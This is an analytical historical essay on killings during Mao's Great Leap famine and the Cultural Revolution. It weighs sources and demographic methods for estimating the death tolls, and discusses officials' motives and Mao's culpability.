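The communes gave local officials unusual freedom to hurt people. Mao told a Politburo meeting in August 1958 that the party should return to its military tradition and did not rely on civil or criminal law to keep order. Zhou Xun finds that most communes set up their own jails or labour camps, known as "little prisons", where officials could lock up anybody they called a saboteur. In one Guangdong commune they detained more than seventy villagers for being "disobedient" or "wilful". When such prisons were full, they held people in the village toilets. Officials in another Guangdong commune clubbed nearly a hundred people to death.

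The Lushan conference made this worse. In Sichuan the party secretary, Li Jingquan, wanted to keep sending grain to the rest of China, and his officials had been searching homes since March 1959. In one brigade in Shizhu County they beat more than 70 per cent of the inhabitants and formed special squads to do the beating. Officials in Youyang County beat 359 people to death in less than a year, by an official estimate.

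Withholding food was an easier punishment, because officials controlled the canteens. They cut the rations of people who worked too slowly or failed to hand over grain. One commune in Sichuan's Hechuan County recorded 496 "abnormal" deaths between 1959 and 1961. Officials beat 62 of these people to death, and another 42 were hanged, buried alive or frightened to death. The other 392 died because someone deprived them of food. An official who took someone off the canteen list during a famine knew that person would starve, so these deaths were closer to "intended" than to "tolerated", whatever Mao himself had in mind.

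Zhou Xun gives Frank Dikötter's estimate that two to three million people were tortured to death or deliberately killed between 1958 and 1961, including those starved as a punishment. Dikötter extrapolated the figure from local reports, and it is much less firm than the evidence that such violence was widespread. Investigators tended to go where things had been worst, and since 2012 the Chinese authorities have closed many of the archives that could provide a check. Local counts also conflict. One tally for the whole of Guangshan, which probably stopped too early, lists 105 people beaten to death in the hunt for grain, but another, for Huaidian commune alone, lists 558 who died during beatings and 636 who died afterwards.

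Some officials acted from fear or ambition, and Zhou Xun thinks most had no ideological conviction. Violence had become a habit. This matters for the claim about ideology because a leader's vision can lead to deaths on a vast scale even when the people carrying it out do not share it.

### Was Mao protecting the plan or himself?

Mao was at least as secure when he began the Leap as he had been at the end of 1957, so fear for his position doesn't explain the launch. But the Leap's worst consequences came after Lushan, where a colleague with long experience of command had just criticised him. A CIA study of the party's factional struggles describes this criticism as the first open attack on Mao's personal leadership and programmes since 1935.

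The campaign against right deviation forced officials to take sides, much as van der Maat's theory predicts, and Mao's supporters used it to remove doubters. But the location of the deaths does not suggest an attack on rivals, because hunger was worst in provinces such as Anhui, Sichuan and Henan, whose party chiefs were among the Leap's keenest supporters.

The policy also damaged the regime. Between September 1960 and late January 1961, gangs robbed state granaries 30,000 times in 23 provinces and regions, according to an incomplete police count cited by Zhou Xun. Religious sects stormed police stations for weapons, and the army had to put them down. Mao had created a threat from below that had barely existed in 1957. That is hard to explain as a simple wish to keep the regime safe, though the policy may still have served a wish to keep himself in charge.

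The most damaging evidence against Mao is his response to bad news. He knew in April 1959 that millions were short of food, and at Lushan he heard detailed criticism from people he had worked with for decades, whom he then punished. When he later had to acknowledge the deaths, he often blamed landlords and other class enemies who had supposedly taken over local government.

There is good evidence that Mao was defending his own standing. In the party's history, leaders who followed a wrong "line", meaning a mistaken overall policy, had usually lost their positions. Ke Qingshi, the Shanghai party chief and an ally of Mao, argued against Peng that such leaders could never correct the line themselves, so the party always had to replace them. By that logic, admitting serious mistakes in the Leap was an argument for removing Mao. On the evening of Mao's speech, some of the critics compared him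 with Stalin in his last years, and this later counted against them.

A January 1962 speech by Liu Shaoqi, by then head of state, further supports this reading. *More Edited Records* (Schoenhals and Stone 1990) translates a passage that the party left out of his official works. Liu told a conference that quite a few of the concrete points in Peng's letter were factually correct and that writing it was no offence. He accused Peng instead of leading a clique, having foreign connections and intending to usurp the party, and said that others who had made similar criticisms could be forgiven. Schoenhals and Stone doubt the charges, and they think Liu was partly trying to keep Mao's support while bringing back officials who had opposed the Leap. The speech is therefore poor evidence about Peng, but it does show that the party could accept his facts once it had condemned him on other grounds.

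But Mao did not behave as if he expected a coup. He told the conference that he thought the army would follow him. In August, in *On Inner-Party Struggle*, he asked what the party would lose if a few more names joined its list of past renegades. In *Comment On P'eng Te-huai's Letter Of 9 September*, Mao (1959) warmly welcomed Peng's self-criticism and recommended that other comrades do the same. Peng lost his ministry but kept his life and, formally, his seat on the Politburo, whereas Stalin had treated generals he feared far more harshly.

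Mao's admissions suggest that he was protecting the project and not only his reputation. He blamed the planners for failing to plan, but he insisted that the main responsibility for the steel campaign was his, when a man concerned only with his reputation would have put it on them. But he refused to give up the communes. He said he would be content if a third of the canteens survived and hoped for half, and he noted that the whole world, including the Soviet Union, had opposed the communes. He could also have dismissed Peng and lowered the grain quotas in the same month. Nobody at Lushan could have stopped him, and lower quotas would have removed the grievance that made Peng's criticism dangerous.

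He did not do so, which suggests that he still believed in the Leap. His standing explains the attack on Peng better than it explains the grain policy, but attacking Peng made that policy harder to change. Once Mao had condemned Peng's letter as an attack on the party, any large cut in procurement would have suggested that Peng was right. Local officials could see this too, and few were willing to ask for such a cut during the winter of 1959–60.

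## Counting the famine dead and finding the causes

For about twenty years after the famine, most outsiders did not know how many people had died, and many doubted that there had been a famine. Chinese officials admitted to droughts and floods but denied that people were starving, and Western journalists repeated their account of the weather. In *Great Leap into Famine*, a sharp review of Dikötter's book on the famine, Ó Gráda (2011) recalls that as late as 1969 the Harvard economist Dwight Perkins wrote that effective public policy and a working transport network had kept the conditions of 1959–61 from causing many millions of deaths.

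Even within the party, the prevailing view at the January 1962 conference where Liu Shaoqi discussed Peng Dehuai's letter was that farming had faced serious problems and some people had died of malnutrition in isolated districts. That changed only after Mao's death, when the State Statistical Bureau released yearly death rates that it had suppressed, along with detailed results from the censuses of 1953, 1964 and 1982. The American demographer Ansley Coale published the first analysis in 1981. *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (Garnaut 2014) lists the four main studies that followed in the 1980s, which estimated between 27 million and 29.5 million excess deaths.

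### How to count people who are missing

Demographers calculate excess deaths with this formula, where Σ means the sum over the famine years:

Excess deaths = Σ (actual death rate − expected death rate) × population

The expected rate, or baseline, is the demographer's estimate of the death rate the country would have had without the famine. The simplest choice is the rate in the last normal year, which for China is 1957, when the official rate was 10.80 deaths per thousand people. The table applies this baseline to the Bureau's published rates.

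| Year | Average population (millions) | Official death rate (per thousand) | Excess over 1957 rate | Excess deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 653 | 11.98 | 1.18 | 0.8 |
| 1959 | 666 | 14.59 | 3.79 | 2.5 |
| 1960 | 667 | 25.43 | 14.63 | 9.8 |
| 1961 | 660 | 14.24 | 3.44 | 2.3 |

The total is about 15.3 million. Almost two thirds of those deaths fall in 1960, the year after Lushan.

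The baseline matters because the calculation applies it to about 650 million people in each of four years. Raising it by one death per thousand removes 2.6 million people from the total. China's official death rate had been falling since 1953, so a demographer who uses the 1953–57 average of about 12.3 per thousand gets only 11 million excess deaths, while one who assumes the rate would have kept falling to 10 gets more than 17 million. Both baselines are plausible, and both estimates use the same record of deaths.

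The official rates are also too low. Many families never reported deaths, especially of babies, and officials in starving districts had reasons not to count them. Demographers can use censuses to estimate the missing deaths. Everyone counted in the 1953 census should reappear in the 1964 census, eleven years older, unless they had died or emigrated. To count children who were born and died between the censuses, they can use later surveys that asked women about all their births. Coale compared such evidence with the registers and found that the official rates had missed more than a third of the deaths between the two censuses.

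If the registers missed a third of all deaths each year, every rate in the table, including the baseline, must rise by half, and the total becomes 23 million. If they missed a third in normal years but two in five during the famine, the total rises to about 30 million. These are illustrations, but they show how demographers could start from a published record of 15 million excess deaths and arrive at nearly twice as many.

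It is easy to correct the famine years for missing deaths but leave the baseline, by mistake, at the uncorrected 10.8. This raises the total to 37 million, of which some 14 million are ordinary deaths that the registers had missed.

The censuses give a better estimate of total deaths over the eleven years than of deaths in any single year, so part of the disagreement is about how to divide a fairly well-known total between normal years and famine years. The four studies of the 1980s drew on much the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

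### From 2.5 million to 45 million

Since the 1990s historians and journalists have used local records that the Bureau did not publish, and have reached higher totals. Cao Shuji, a population historian, worked from gazetteers, the official local histories that Chinese counties compile. Yang Jisheng drew on internal party investigations and compared several scholars' estimates. Dikötter used provincial and city archives. Chris Bramall's *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province* calls the new literature revisionist because its totals exceed the conventional scholarly figure of 30 million.

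| Estimate | Deaths (millions) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sun Jingxian (2011, 2013) | under 2.5 | Household registers, with most missing people treated as migrants |
| Jiang Zhenghua | 17 | Demographic reconstruction |
| Ashton and co-authors (1984) | 29.5 | Official data released in the early 1980s |
| Cao Shuji (2005) | 32.5 | Local gazetteers |
| Yang Jisheng (2008) | 36 | Party records and other scholars' estimates |
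| Dikötter (2010) | at least 45 | Cao's total, raised after comparison with archives |

Dikötter's estimate is the best known, but it is the least secure of the high ones. He raised Cao's 32.5 million by up to half because archival reports in some places gave more deaths than the gazetteers did. Ó Gráda objects that the archives do not separate famine deaths from normal ones, so the total still depends on the baseline, or normal death rate, which Dikötter puts at 10 per thousand. The true rate just after the revolution was probably about 25. Ó Gráda points out that if the communists had really cut it to 10 in less than a decade, they would have saved more than thirty million lives, and "one can hardly have it both ways". Dikötter's calculation is close to the mistake described above, since it sets a fuller count of the dead against a baseline from the incomplete registers. Raising the baseline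 from 10 to 15 lowers any total for the four years by about 13 million.

Archival figures can also be wrong in either direction. An official might hide deaths to protect his career or exaggerate them to get a lower grain quota. Dikötter also counts a longer famine than most, dating it in *Key Arguments* from early 1958 to late 1962. None of this rules out his total of 45 million, but specialist demographers had proposed between 18 million and 32.5 million, and he did not work through the assumptions behind the difference.

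The lowest figure comes from Sun Jingxian, a retired mathematics professor. He argues that the Leap moved tens of millions of peasants into towns and then sent them home, and that they dropped out of the household registers on the way. On his account, most of the missing people were alive, and there were fewer than 2.5 million "nutritional deaths". Party journals published his articles in 2013, while Yang's book remained banned in mainland China.

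Lost registrations can distort a population total, but Garnaut shows that Sun was explaining a gap between two of the least reliable series in Chinese statistics, the yearly record of births and deaths and the yearly total population. Officials commonly adjusted the population total to fit the economic plan's assumption of 2 or 3 per cent annual growth. Sun ignored the censuses and the fertility surveys. One of his allies, the independent scholar Yang Songlin, noticed that China had fewer people over 65 in 1964 than in 1953, and far fewer in Henan, Anhui, Shandong, Sichuan and Gansu. Registration errors are unlikely to have fallen so heavily on old people in the provinces with the worst famine.

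An estimate of roughly 30 million has the best support, and I would not put much weight on the difference between 27 million and 36 million. These totals count all deaths above the expected number, whatever the cause. They already include people whom officials beat to death, so Dikötter's estimate of two to three million victims of violence should not be added to them. Ó Gráda calls Dikötter's figures for deaths from beatings, suicide and labour camps weakly supported guesses.

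Most of the others seem to have died of hunger rather than disease. In most famines before the 1950s, epidemics killed more people than hunger did, but in China the local evidence points mainly to starvation and oedema, the swelling that severe malnutrition causes. Health campaigns earlier in the decade had almost eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera. The ban on leaving the villages may also have slowed the spread of disease.

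### Weather, or food in the wrong places

The party blamed the famine mainly on natural disasters. Liu Shaoqi, repeating what peasants in Hunan had told him, said it was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. The economist Y. Y. Kueh concluded from the share of crops damaged by weather that drought and floods accounted for most of the harvest shortfall in 1960 and 1961, although he thought a farming crisis was inevitable even without them. But some of the damage reports came from officials who wanted an excuse. Ó Gráda notes that weather stations, whose staff had no such motive, did record exceptional conditions in several places, though hardly enough to explain why some regions lost so much more of their harvest than others.

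A bad harvest is also only a partial explanation, because the country may still have had enough food. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, tested this with data for nineteen provinces. They estimated that an average person needed 804 calories a day to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. In 1959, after the state had taken its grain, the countryside still held about 2,329 calories per person per day. By this estimate, the villages together had nearly three times what they needed to avoid mass death. Since people starved anyway, some villages must have had far more food than others.

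That margin is probably too generous, because the calculation subtracts what the state took but not what villages needed for seed and animals. If those took 15 per cent of the harvest, as in the example of the 1,000-person village, about 1,900 calories would remain. Ó Gráda adds that the harvest figures may still include some of the Leap's exaggerations and may be for unhusked grain, which would narrow the margin further. Even so, the average would have to fall by more than half to reach the survival line, so the point about distribution holds.

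The most obvious inequality was between town and country. The state guaranteed grain rations to townspeople, and peasants ate what remained. Even when the government cut urban rations during the famine, it usually kept them above subsistence. By Cao's figures, the death rate in Anhui, the province that lost the largest share of its people, rose 3.6-fold in towns and almost eightfold in the countryside.

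In 2000, Justin Lin and Dennis Yang tested the effect of this urban bias by comparing provinces. They found that famine mortality was higher where grain output had fallen below the province's usual level and where more of the population lived in towns. Villages in more urban provinces had to feed more townspeople, who had first claim on the grain. This helps explain who starved within a province, but not why the state took so much grain from some rural provinces with few towns to feed.

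### Ambitious officials and rigid quotas

*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) explains famine deaths by the ambition of provincial leaders. The party's Central Committee had full members, who could vote, and alternate members, who could not. A provincial leader who was only an alternate had more to gain from pleasing Mao, since promotion would bring much greater power and privileges. Kung and Chen compared provinces by their leaders' rank and found that excessive procurement was about 3 per cent higher under alternate members, which was associated with roughly 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. They concluded that political rank alone could explain 16.8 per cent of the excess death rate.

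This became a standard finding, but it is no longer safe to rely on. The *Expression of Concern* (2023) from the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the article, states that it may contain errors "that make the core findings unreliable". The errors include inaccurate descriptions of some statistical models and mistakes in compiling the indicators. The original data are no longer available, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis.

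*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) had meanwhile used a better design, comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. These leaders should have been similar in most respects, so a sudden difference in grain procurement at the line would suggest that rank itself was the cause. Kung again found that rank affected how much grain a leader took, and the gap was especially wide near the line. This gives some support to the career-incentive explanation, although Kung also co-wrote the original study. Career incentives fit the conduct of men like Lu Xianwen in Xinyang, but how many deaths those incentives caused across the country remains unknown.

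Meng and colleagues offered an explanation that does not depend on officials' characters. They began with an odd pattern, that during the famine death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person. Officials might have created this pattern by exaggerating harvests in the worst-hit places, so the researchers did not use the reported figures from those years. They worked out how weather, soil, land and rural population had determined harvests in the years before and after the Leap, and used that relationship to estimate what each province should have grown during it. They then fitted an equation of this form:

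log deaths next year = α × log grain + β × (log grain × famine year) + controls

The controls include total and urban population. The coefficient α measures the link between food production and deaths in ordinary years, and α + β measures it during the famine. There was no clear link in ordinary years. For the harvests of 1958 to 1960 the link was positive and statistically significant, and it was especially strong between the 1959 harvest and deaths in 1960. A separate test in 511 counties showed the same pattern, using the number of people in each birth year who were still alive in 1990, which Mao's statisticians could not have falsified. Counties with good natural conditions for grain had unusually few survivors among people born around the famine.

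The researchers blame a procurement system that was progressive and inflexible. The state took a larger share from fertile regions, and it fixed the amounts in advance based on past harvests. Suppose it plans to leave every region 250 kilograms of grain per person and take the rest. It expects a fertile region to grow 400 kilograms per person and a poor one to grow 260, so their quotas are 150 and 10. Then both harvests fall by a quarter, but the quotas stay the same. The fertile region grows 300 kilograms per person and keeps 150, which is less than the poor region keeps, since it grows 195 and gives up only 10.

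In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of all famine deaths. This share can't be added to Kung and Chen's 16.8 per cent because the two may overlap, since an ambitious leader may be the reason that nobody lowered a rigid quota. Meng and colleagues' main sample also leaves out Sichuan and Gansu, two of the worst-hit provinces.

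Ó Gráda's own earlier work seems to contradict them, because he found that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and where harvests fell furthest. The conflict may come partly from measuring different things, since a province can grow a lot of grain per person and still be poor. In both accounts, people died where the harvest fell far below what planners had expected.

The quota mechanism matters for the question of motive because it could have killed millions of people without anyone lying about a harvest or wanting peasants dead. But it cannot be the whole explanation. False harvest reports clearly mattered in Xinyang, and officials kept enforcing the quotas after the shortage was plain. Weak communications explain part of the delay in responding, and the campaign after Lushan explains more of it.

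### Half the people, or half the projects?

The remark most often quoted to prove that Mao accepted mass starvation comes from a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959. Dikötter writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that on 25 March Mao ordered the party to procure up to a third of the grain and commented that it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. The journalist Mark O'Neill, in *A calamity made by man*, calls the remark irrefutable proof that Mao knew of mass starvation and condoned it. He prints a slightly longer version from Zhou Xun's collection of documents, which begins with a warning that distributing resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap.

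That opening sounds more like a comment on investment than on famine, and a fuller record supports this reading. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production* (1959) is a transcript of a copy from the Hebei provincial archives, dated 26 March. When Bo Yibo's report reached the need to cut some projects, Deng Xiaoping, then the party's general secretary, said the cuts had to be bloody if the year's plan was to be safe. Mao agreed that the planners were too soft-hearted and said that scattering their forces would wreck the Leap. If nobody had enough to eat, he asked, should everyone die, or half? He went straight on to 1,078 industrial projects, saying he approved if the country could complete them but saw no point in attempting so many if it could not.

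In this copy the hungry mouths are construction projects competing for steel and machinery, and Mao was telling his planners to let some of them die, a callous figure of speech to use in a hungry country. In an earlier article, *Hard Facts and Half-Truths* (2013), Garnaut had objected that Dikötter's reading went against the plain wording of the document. I think he is right. The Hebei text is only one note-taker's version, and the archive also holds a copy from Gansu that Dikötter obtained, *Mao Zedong's Interjections at the March 26, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai* (1959). The exact words may differ between copies. But the subject was industry, and a leader ordering half the peasantry to starve would not have moved on immediately to the number of projects.

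The case against Mao does not depend on the quotation. His instruction to take up to a third of the grain was literal, and Dikötter argues more broadly that Mao received many reports from the countryside, some of them handwritten, and pushed for more grain anyway. A volume of the party's official history claims instead that Mao recognised the Leap's problems and "worked hard to correct them", according to Radio Free Asia's *Mao's Great Famine Reexamined*. That is partly true of the spring of 1959, when he made communes return property they had seized, but not of the following autumn.

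Ó Gráda defends a middle position, that Mao was guilty of "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" but did not knowingly starve millions. He points out that China had no Soviet-style secret police to tell its leaders what was happening and relied on poorly supervised local officials. Mao's doctor doubted that he really knew. When graphic reports from Xinyang reached Mao in late October 1960, he was visibly shaken, and the leadership began to change course. Liu Shaoqi supported the Leap until he visited his home village in Hunan in 1961 and saw the damage. Ó Gráda also notes that China's leaders ordered few of the deaths in the way that Soviet leaders ordered deaths in the camps.

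This is persuasive about the scale of the deaths, which Mao may not have grasped until most of the victims were dead, but less so about the hunger, because he had known since April 1959 that millions of people had no food. He probably did not foresee the first deaths, but he at least tolerated those of the winter of 1959–60, and he chose not to find out how many people were dying. He was partly to blame for his own ignorance, since he had punished Peng for bringing him bad news.

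## The Cultural Revolution: who killed whom, and why, 1966–1971

Mao lost some of his standing because of the famine. At the party conference of January 1962 he criticised himself in front of seven thousand officials, and over the next few years Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping ran the recovery. They gave peasants back their private plots, and some provinces let households farm separately. Mao remained party chairman, but he later complained that the two men had treated him like a dead man at his own funeral. In 1966 he called on students, and then workers, to rise against party officials. Historians disagree about whether he acted from conviction or to get rid of rivals.

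### A new class inside the party

By 1956 the party had taken over the land and the factories, so by ordinary Marxist reasoning China no longer had an exploiting class. Stalin had warned that remnants of the old exploiting class would resist, but Mao came to fear the officials who had replaced it. These officials decided who worked where, who ate well and whose children went to good schools, and they could use public property almost as if they owned it. He thought they would in time become a new bourgeoisie and pass their privileges on to their children.

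Mao believed this had already happened in the Soviet Union. In July 1964 China's main newspapers printed a long attack on Khrushchev, which Mao had helped revise. It accused a privileged layer of Soviet officials of turning their power into private income and bringing back capitalism under a communist name. These officials had not needed a coup, because they already held office.

If socialism itself produced such people, every generation would have to repeat the revolution. In a July 1966 letter to his wife, Jiang Qing, Mao expected another upheaval in seven or eight years. The party also could not be trusted to purge itself, since the officials in charge would be among the suspects. Mao thought he had seen this in a campaign against corrupt rural officials that began in 1963, which Liu had run by sending teams of other officials into the villages. In January 1965 Mao insisted on new guidelines,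 which directed the campaign against people in authority within the party who were "taking the capitalist road". The party's theorists later named the doctrine "continuing the revolution under the dictatorship of the proletariat", and a congress wrote it into the party constitution in 1969.

The doctrine greatly widened the range of possible enemies. A class label applied to a family that the party had already dispossessed, but a capitalist roader could be anyone in office, including the head of state. Yet the party never abolished the old labels, and the people who carried them remained much easier to attack than officials.

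### The removal of Liu Shaoqi

The rival account starts from Mao's weakened position. *China's Cultural Revolution, Explained* (Ramzy, 2016), a short New York Times guide, calls the movement "fundamentally about elite politics", an attempt by Mao to reassert control by setting radical young people against the party hierarchy. Mao had reason to worry about his colleagues. Khrushchev's colleagues, who had earlier failed to remove him, deposed him in October 1964. A month later the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a Chinese marshal at a Moscow reception that the Soviets had got rid of Khrushchev and the Chinese should now get rid of Mao. In 1970 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that he had decided in January 1965 that Liu had to go.

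Other signs of fear do not depend on doctrine. In December 1965 Mao removed Luo Ruiqing, the army's chief of staff and a former minister of public security. In May 1966 the Politburo condemned Luo and Peng Zhen, who ran Beijing, and extra troops moved into the capital. Lin Biao, the defence minister, gave the meeting a long speech about coups around the world and said that Mao had spent months taking precautions against one.

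But removing Liu was easy. In June 1966 Liu sent work teams into Beijing's universities to control the students who had begun denouncing their teachers. Mao returned to the capital in July, accused the teams of suppressing the movement and had them withdrawn. In August he wrote a poster urging people to "bombard the headquarters", and a Central Committee meeting moved Liu from second place in the leadership to eighth, which nobody resisted. If Mao had only wanted to get rid of Liu, he could have stopped then, but the upheaval went on for two more years. The party expelled Liu in October 1968 as a "renegade, traitor and scab", and he died in detention in November 1969, after his captors denied him proper medical care.

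Rivalry therefore explains the first victims and the date better than it explains the method. Stalin had purged his party with the secret police, and Mao could have relied on the army and the meetings that had already removed Luo and Peng. Instead he mobilised the public to attack the party, as the theory of a new class required. Liu had friends throughout the party organisation, but their behaviour in August 1966 suggests that they were not enough of an obstacle to force Mao to go around it.

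The two motives may have been inseparable in Mao's mind. According to Liu's widow and son, Liu warned Mao in July 1962 that history would record that people had eaten each other during the famine. Mao replied that Liu had already given up the policies of the Leap and the collective fields, and asked what would happen after his own death. He was worried about both the revolution and his reputation, and only a different successor could reliably protect either.

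### Students, rebels and soldiers

The violence began in the schools. On 5 August 1966 pupils at a girls' school in Beijing beat Bian Zhongyun, its deputy head, to death. The Red Guards, groups of students who had sworn to defend Mao, searched homes across the city for gold, old books and signs of sympathy with the Nationalists. By an official count, they and their imitators killed 1,772 people in Beijing in August and September. In the rural county of Daxing, south of the city, local officials and militiamen killed 325 people, including babies, from families with bad class labels in less than a week.

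The state had told its police to stand aside. *The death toll of the Cultural Revolution* (2026), a blog post, quotes an order that barred the police from entering schools and from interfering with the student movement under any pretext. They could arrest only "active counterrevolutionaries". Mao told colleagues on 23 August that Beijing was too civilised and that the disorder should continue for some months.

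Most people associate these scenes with the Cultural Revolution, but they account for less than a tenth of the deaths. The second phase began when rebels moved from humiliating officials to replacing them. In January 1967 radicals in Shanghai overthrew the city's leaders with Mao's approval, and others quickly copied them. Walder (2014), in *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971*, used local histories from 2,213 cities and counties to date these "power seizures". Just under half of all local governments fell in January, and more than three quarters had fallen by the end of March. Many of the rebels were cadres, meaning party and government officials, who seized power from their superiors in a rebellion from within the party state, according to a Stanford News (2019) summary of a later study by Walder.

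Mao then sent in the army to help the rebels build a new order. By the end of March troops had intervened in 70 per cent of cities and counties. But the rebels were usually divided, and a commander who supported one group made an enemy of the others. Walder and Chu (2020), who analysed 17,319 political events from the local histories, found that the fighting escalated even though the army was present almost everywhere. Rival alliances fought with rifles and sometimes artillery, and each side had good reason to fear defeat, since the winners would decide who had been a counterrevolutionary. In July 1967 Mao suggested arming the left. He also had to leave Wuhan hurriedly by air that month, after soldiers and workers there turned on his envoys. His own campaign had put him in more personal danger than at any time since 1949.

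Mao ended the fighting during 1968. The army disarmed the factions and installed revolutionary committees, new local governments made up of officers, approved officials and a few rebel leaders. The share of cities and counties with a committee rose from 18 per cent at the end of 1967 to 91.5 per cent by November 1968. Many earlier accounts stopped at this point, with order restored.

### What the authorities did after restoring order

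The revolutionary committees' first large task was a campaign to "cleanse the class ranks". Factories, schools, offices and communes investigated their own people for hidden enemies, such as former Nationalists, landlords who had disguised their origins, and anyone with relatives abroad. Rebels from the losing factions were obvious targets, but the campaign soon reached people who had taken no part in the fighting. The investigators locked suspects up, often in the workplace, and beat them until they confessed and named others. People died mainly by execution after political trials, under harsh interrogation in captivity, or by suicide.

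The "One Strike, Three Anti" campaign followed in early 1970, against counterrevolution, corruption, speculation and waste. Investigators later looked among former rebels for members of a supposed "May 16" conspiracy. Tufts University's case study describes purges from February 1971 to 1976, in which the authorities could remove almost any opponent by blaming him for the earlier violence. It estimates that these purges killed thousands.

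Walder's data include the dates and death tolls of 14,313 events between June 1966 and December 1971. He could tie 176,226 deaths to specific events, as follows.

| Type of event | Events | Deaths | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed fighting between rebel factions | 4,376 | 30,937 | 18% |
| Other actions by rebels, including Red Guards | 3,703 | 6,109 | 3% |
| Cleansing the Class Ranks | 2,015 | 96,109 | 55% |
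| One Strike, Three Anti | 1,782 | 9,281 | 5% |
| Other actions by the authorities | 1,955 | 24,988 | 14% |
| Unclear who was responsible | 482 | 8,802 | 5% |

The rebels account for 56 per cent of the events but only 21 per cent of the deaths. The authorities account for 74 per cent of the deaths and more than 90 per cent of the people who suffered political persecution. In one sentence of his conclusion, Walder attributes half of all deaths to factional fighting, but his own data do not support this. Deaths peaked between the spring and early autumn of 1968, while the revolutionary committees were taking over, and rose to a smaller peak in early 1970, long after the fighting had stopped. Walder concludes that restoring order did far more harm than the disorder had.

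### Counting from county histories

Nearly all of these figures come from local annals, the gazetteers that counties and cities began publishing again in the 1980s. Walder and Yang Su were the first to use them to study this period nationally. In *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside* (2003), they drew on 1,520 county annals and estimated that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died in rural China, that a similar number were permanently injured, and that 36 million suffered some form of persecution. Until then, many scholars had thought the movement hardly touched remote villages.

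For the 2014 article Walder added the cities and nearly all the remaining counties outside Tibet. If an account described killings but gave no number, his coders entered zero. The published annals still yielded 232,799 deaths, and internal party documents for 103 places raised this to 273,934. To estimate the national total, he had to work out how many deaths the annals left out.

The local annals left out many deaths. Those of Jiangsu province list 3,877, but a provincial history gives more than 30,000. Tianjin and Beijing were about the same size, yet Tianjin's annals record 343 deaths and Beijing's 5,807. Much of the difference came from provincial editors, some of whom told compilers to cover the period only in general terms.

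Walder estimated the gap in two ways, each using 17 places outside the Guangxi region for which he had both the annals and unpublished internal figures. On average, the annals gave 26.7 per cent of the internal death toll. For the first estimate, he assumed that places reporting no deaths had left them out, and gave them the same death rate as places that reported some. This produced about 309,000 deaths, which he divided by 0.267 to get 1.16 million. For the second, he applied the 17 places' internal death rate, 2.1 per thousand, to China's 731 million people, which gave 1.53 million. A statistical model that corrected for accounts that were short or reported no deaths gave a wider range, 0.89 million to 1.98 million, depending on the reporting rate. He settled on 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths and thought the higher end more likely. His 2019 estimate, as reported by Stanford News, was 1.6 million.

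The 17 places are the weakest part of the estimate. The 26.7 per cent figure is an average of local rates, in which a county with ten deaths counts as much as one with a thousand. Across all 17 places combined, the annals reported only 15.5 per cent of the deaths in the internal records. If that rate is the right one, 309,000 becomes about 2 million. But detailed internal records may have survived, or reached scholars, mainly from places where something terrible had happened, in which case both calculations are too high. Walder's upper limit is 2.42 million, the total if all of China had been as deadly as Guangxi.

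The estimated share of deaths caused by the authorities depends on a different assumption, that the annals omitted killings by officials and by rebels at about the same rate. The official line after Mao's death blamed the rebels for the chaos, so compilers had a motive to play down killings by the authorities. But the party also reviewed and overturned many verdicts from the later campaigns, and those reviews left records that nobody kept for rebels shot in street battles. These biases push in opposite directions. Even if the annals had missed twice as large a share of the deaths caused by rebels, the authorities would still have killed far more people.

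Roughly two people per thousand died, a much lower rate than in Cambodia but somewhat higher than the 1.3 per thousand that the party reported executing in the early 1950s. Walder estimates that for every person who died, another 19 were persecuted and survived.

### Neighbours who killed neighbours

Some of the worst killing took place in villages where there had been no fighting. Su opens *Collective Killings in Rural China during the Cultural Revolution* with a man he calls Sha Kaichu, a tractor driver in Hunan province who had fought in Korea. Sha had committed no crime, but his father had been a landlord, whom villagers killed during land reform. In the autumn of 1967 the village militia seized Sha and five other sons of landlords, set off with them for the commune headquarters, and killed them by the road. The killers had one rifle and did not want to waste bullets, so they clubbed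 five of the six to death. Sha was killed by his next-door neighbour, who lived in the house that land reform had taken from Sha's father and who went home shouting that it was great.

Such killings were public, and the killers did not hide afterwards. They murdered people, including children, for their descent. Su compares this choice of victims to genocide. These families had lived under surveillance since land reform and were no danger to anybody.

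Su objects to the state-policy model, in which officials carry out a government's decision to exterminate a group. He found no such order from Beijing, and no professional killers. He argues that the state had created the victims by labelling them class enemies, and that its propaganda in 1967 and 1968 told villagers the country was in a kind of war with these enemies. The courts and the police had stopped working, so nobody would punish a murder. Local leaders and militia commanders could prove their loyalty, or settle a feud, by announcing that the landlords' families were planning a massacre and calling a meeting to organise a first strike. Villages in these provinces often had rival clans, which made it easier to treat some neighbours as outsiders.

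This also helps explain why mass killings happened in some counties and not others. Su's *State Sponsorship or State Failure?* compared 189 county annals from three provinces and found that mass killings were widespread in Guangxi and Guangdong but rare in Hubei. They clustered in the months when revolutionary committees were forming, and in poor, remote counties that had more party members. Party members passed on the call for class struggle, and distance kept higher officials from stopping the killings. Politics also mattered, because Beijing had backed the rebels in Hubei after the Wuhan crisis, while in Guangxi and Guangdong the old military and party leaders kept control and were crushing the rebels when the killings spread.

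The scale of these killings is uncertain. Su writes that neighbours killed at least 400,000 people, and possibly as many as three million. The upper figure is hard to accept, since it is twice the highest estimate that he and Walder made for rural deaths of every kind. Local evidence is better. ChinaFile's *When the Chinese Were Unspeakable* reports that killers in Daoxian county, Hunan, murdered more than 4,000 people in 66 days in 1967, and that the toll passed 9,000 as the killing spread to nearby counties.

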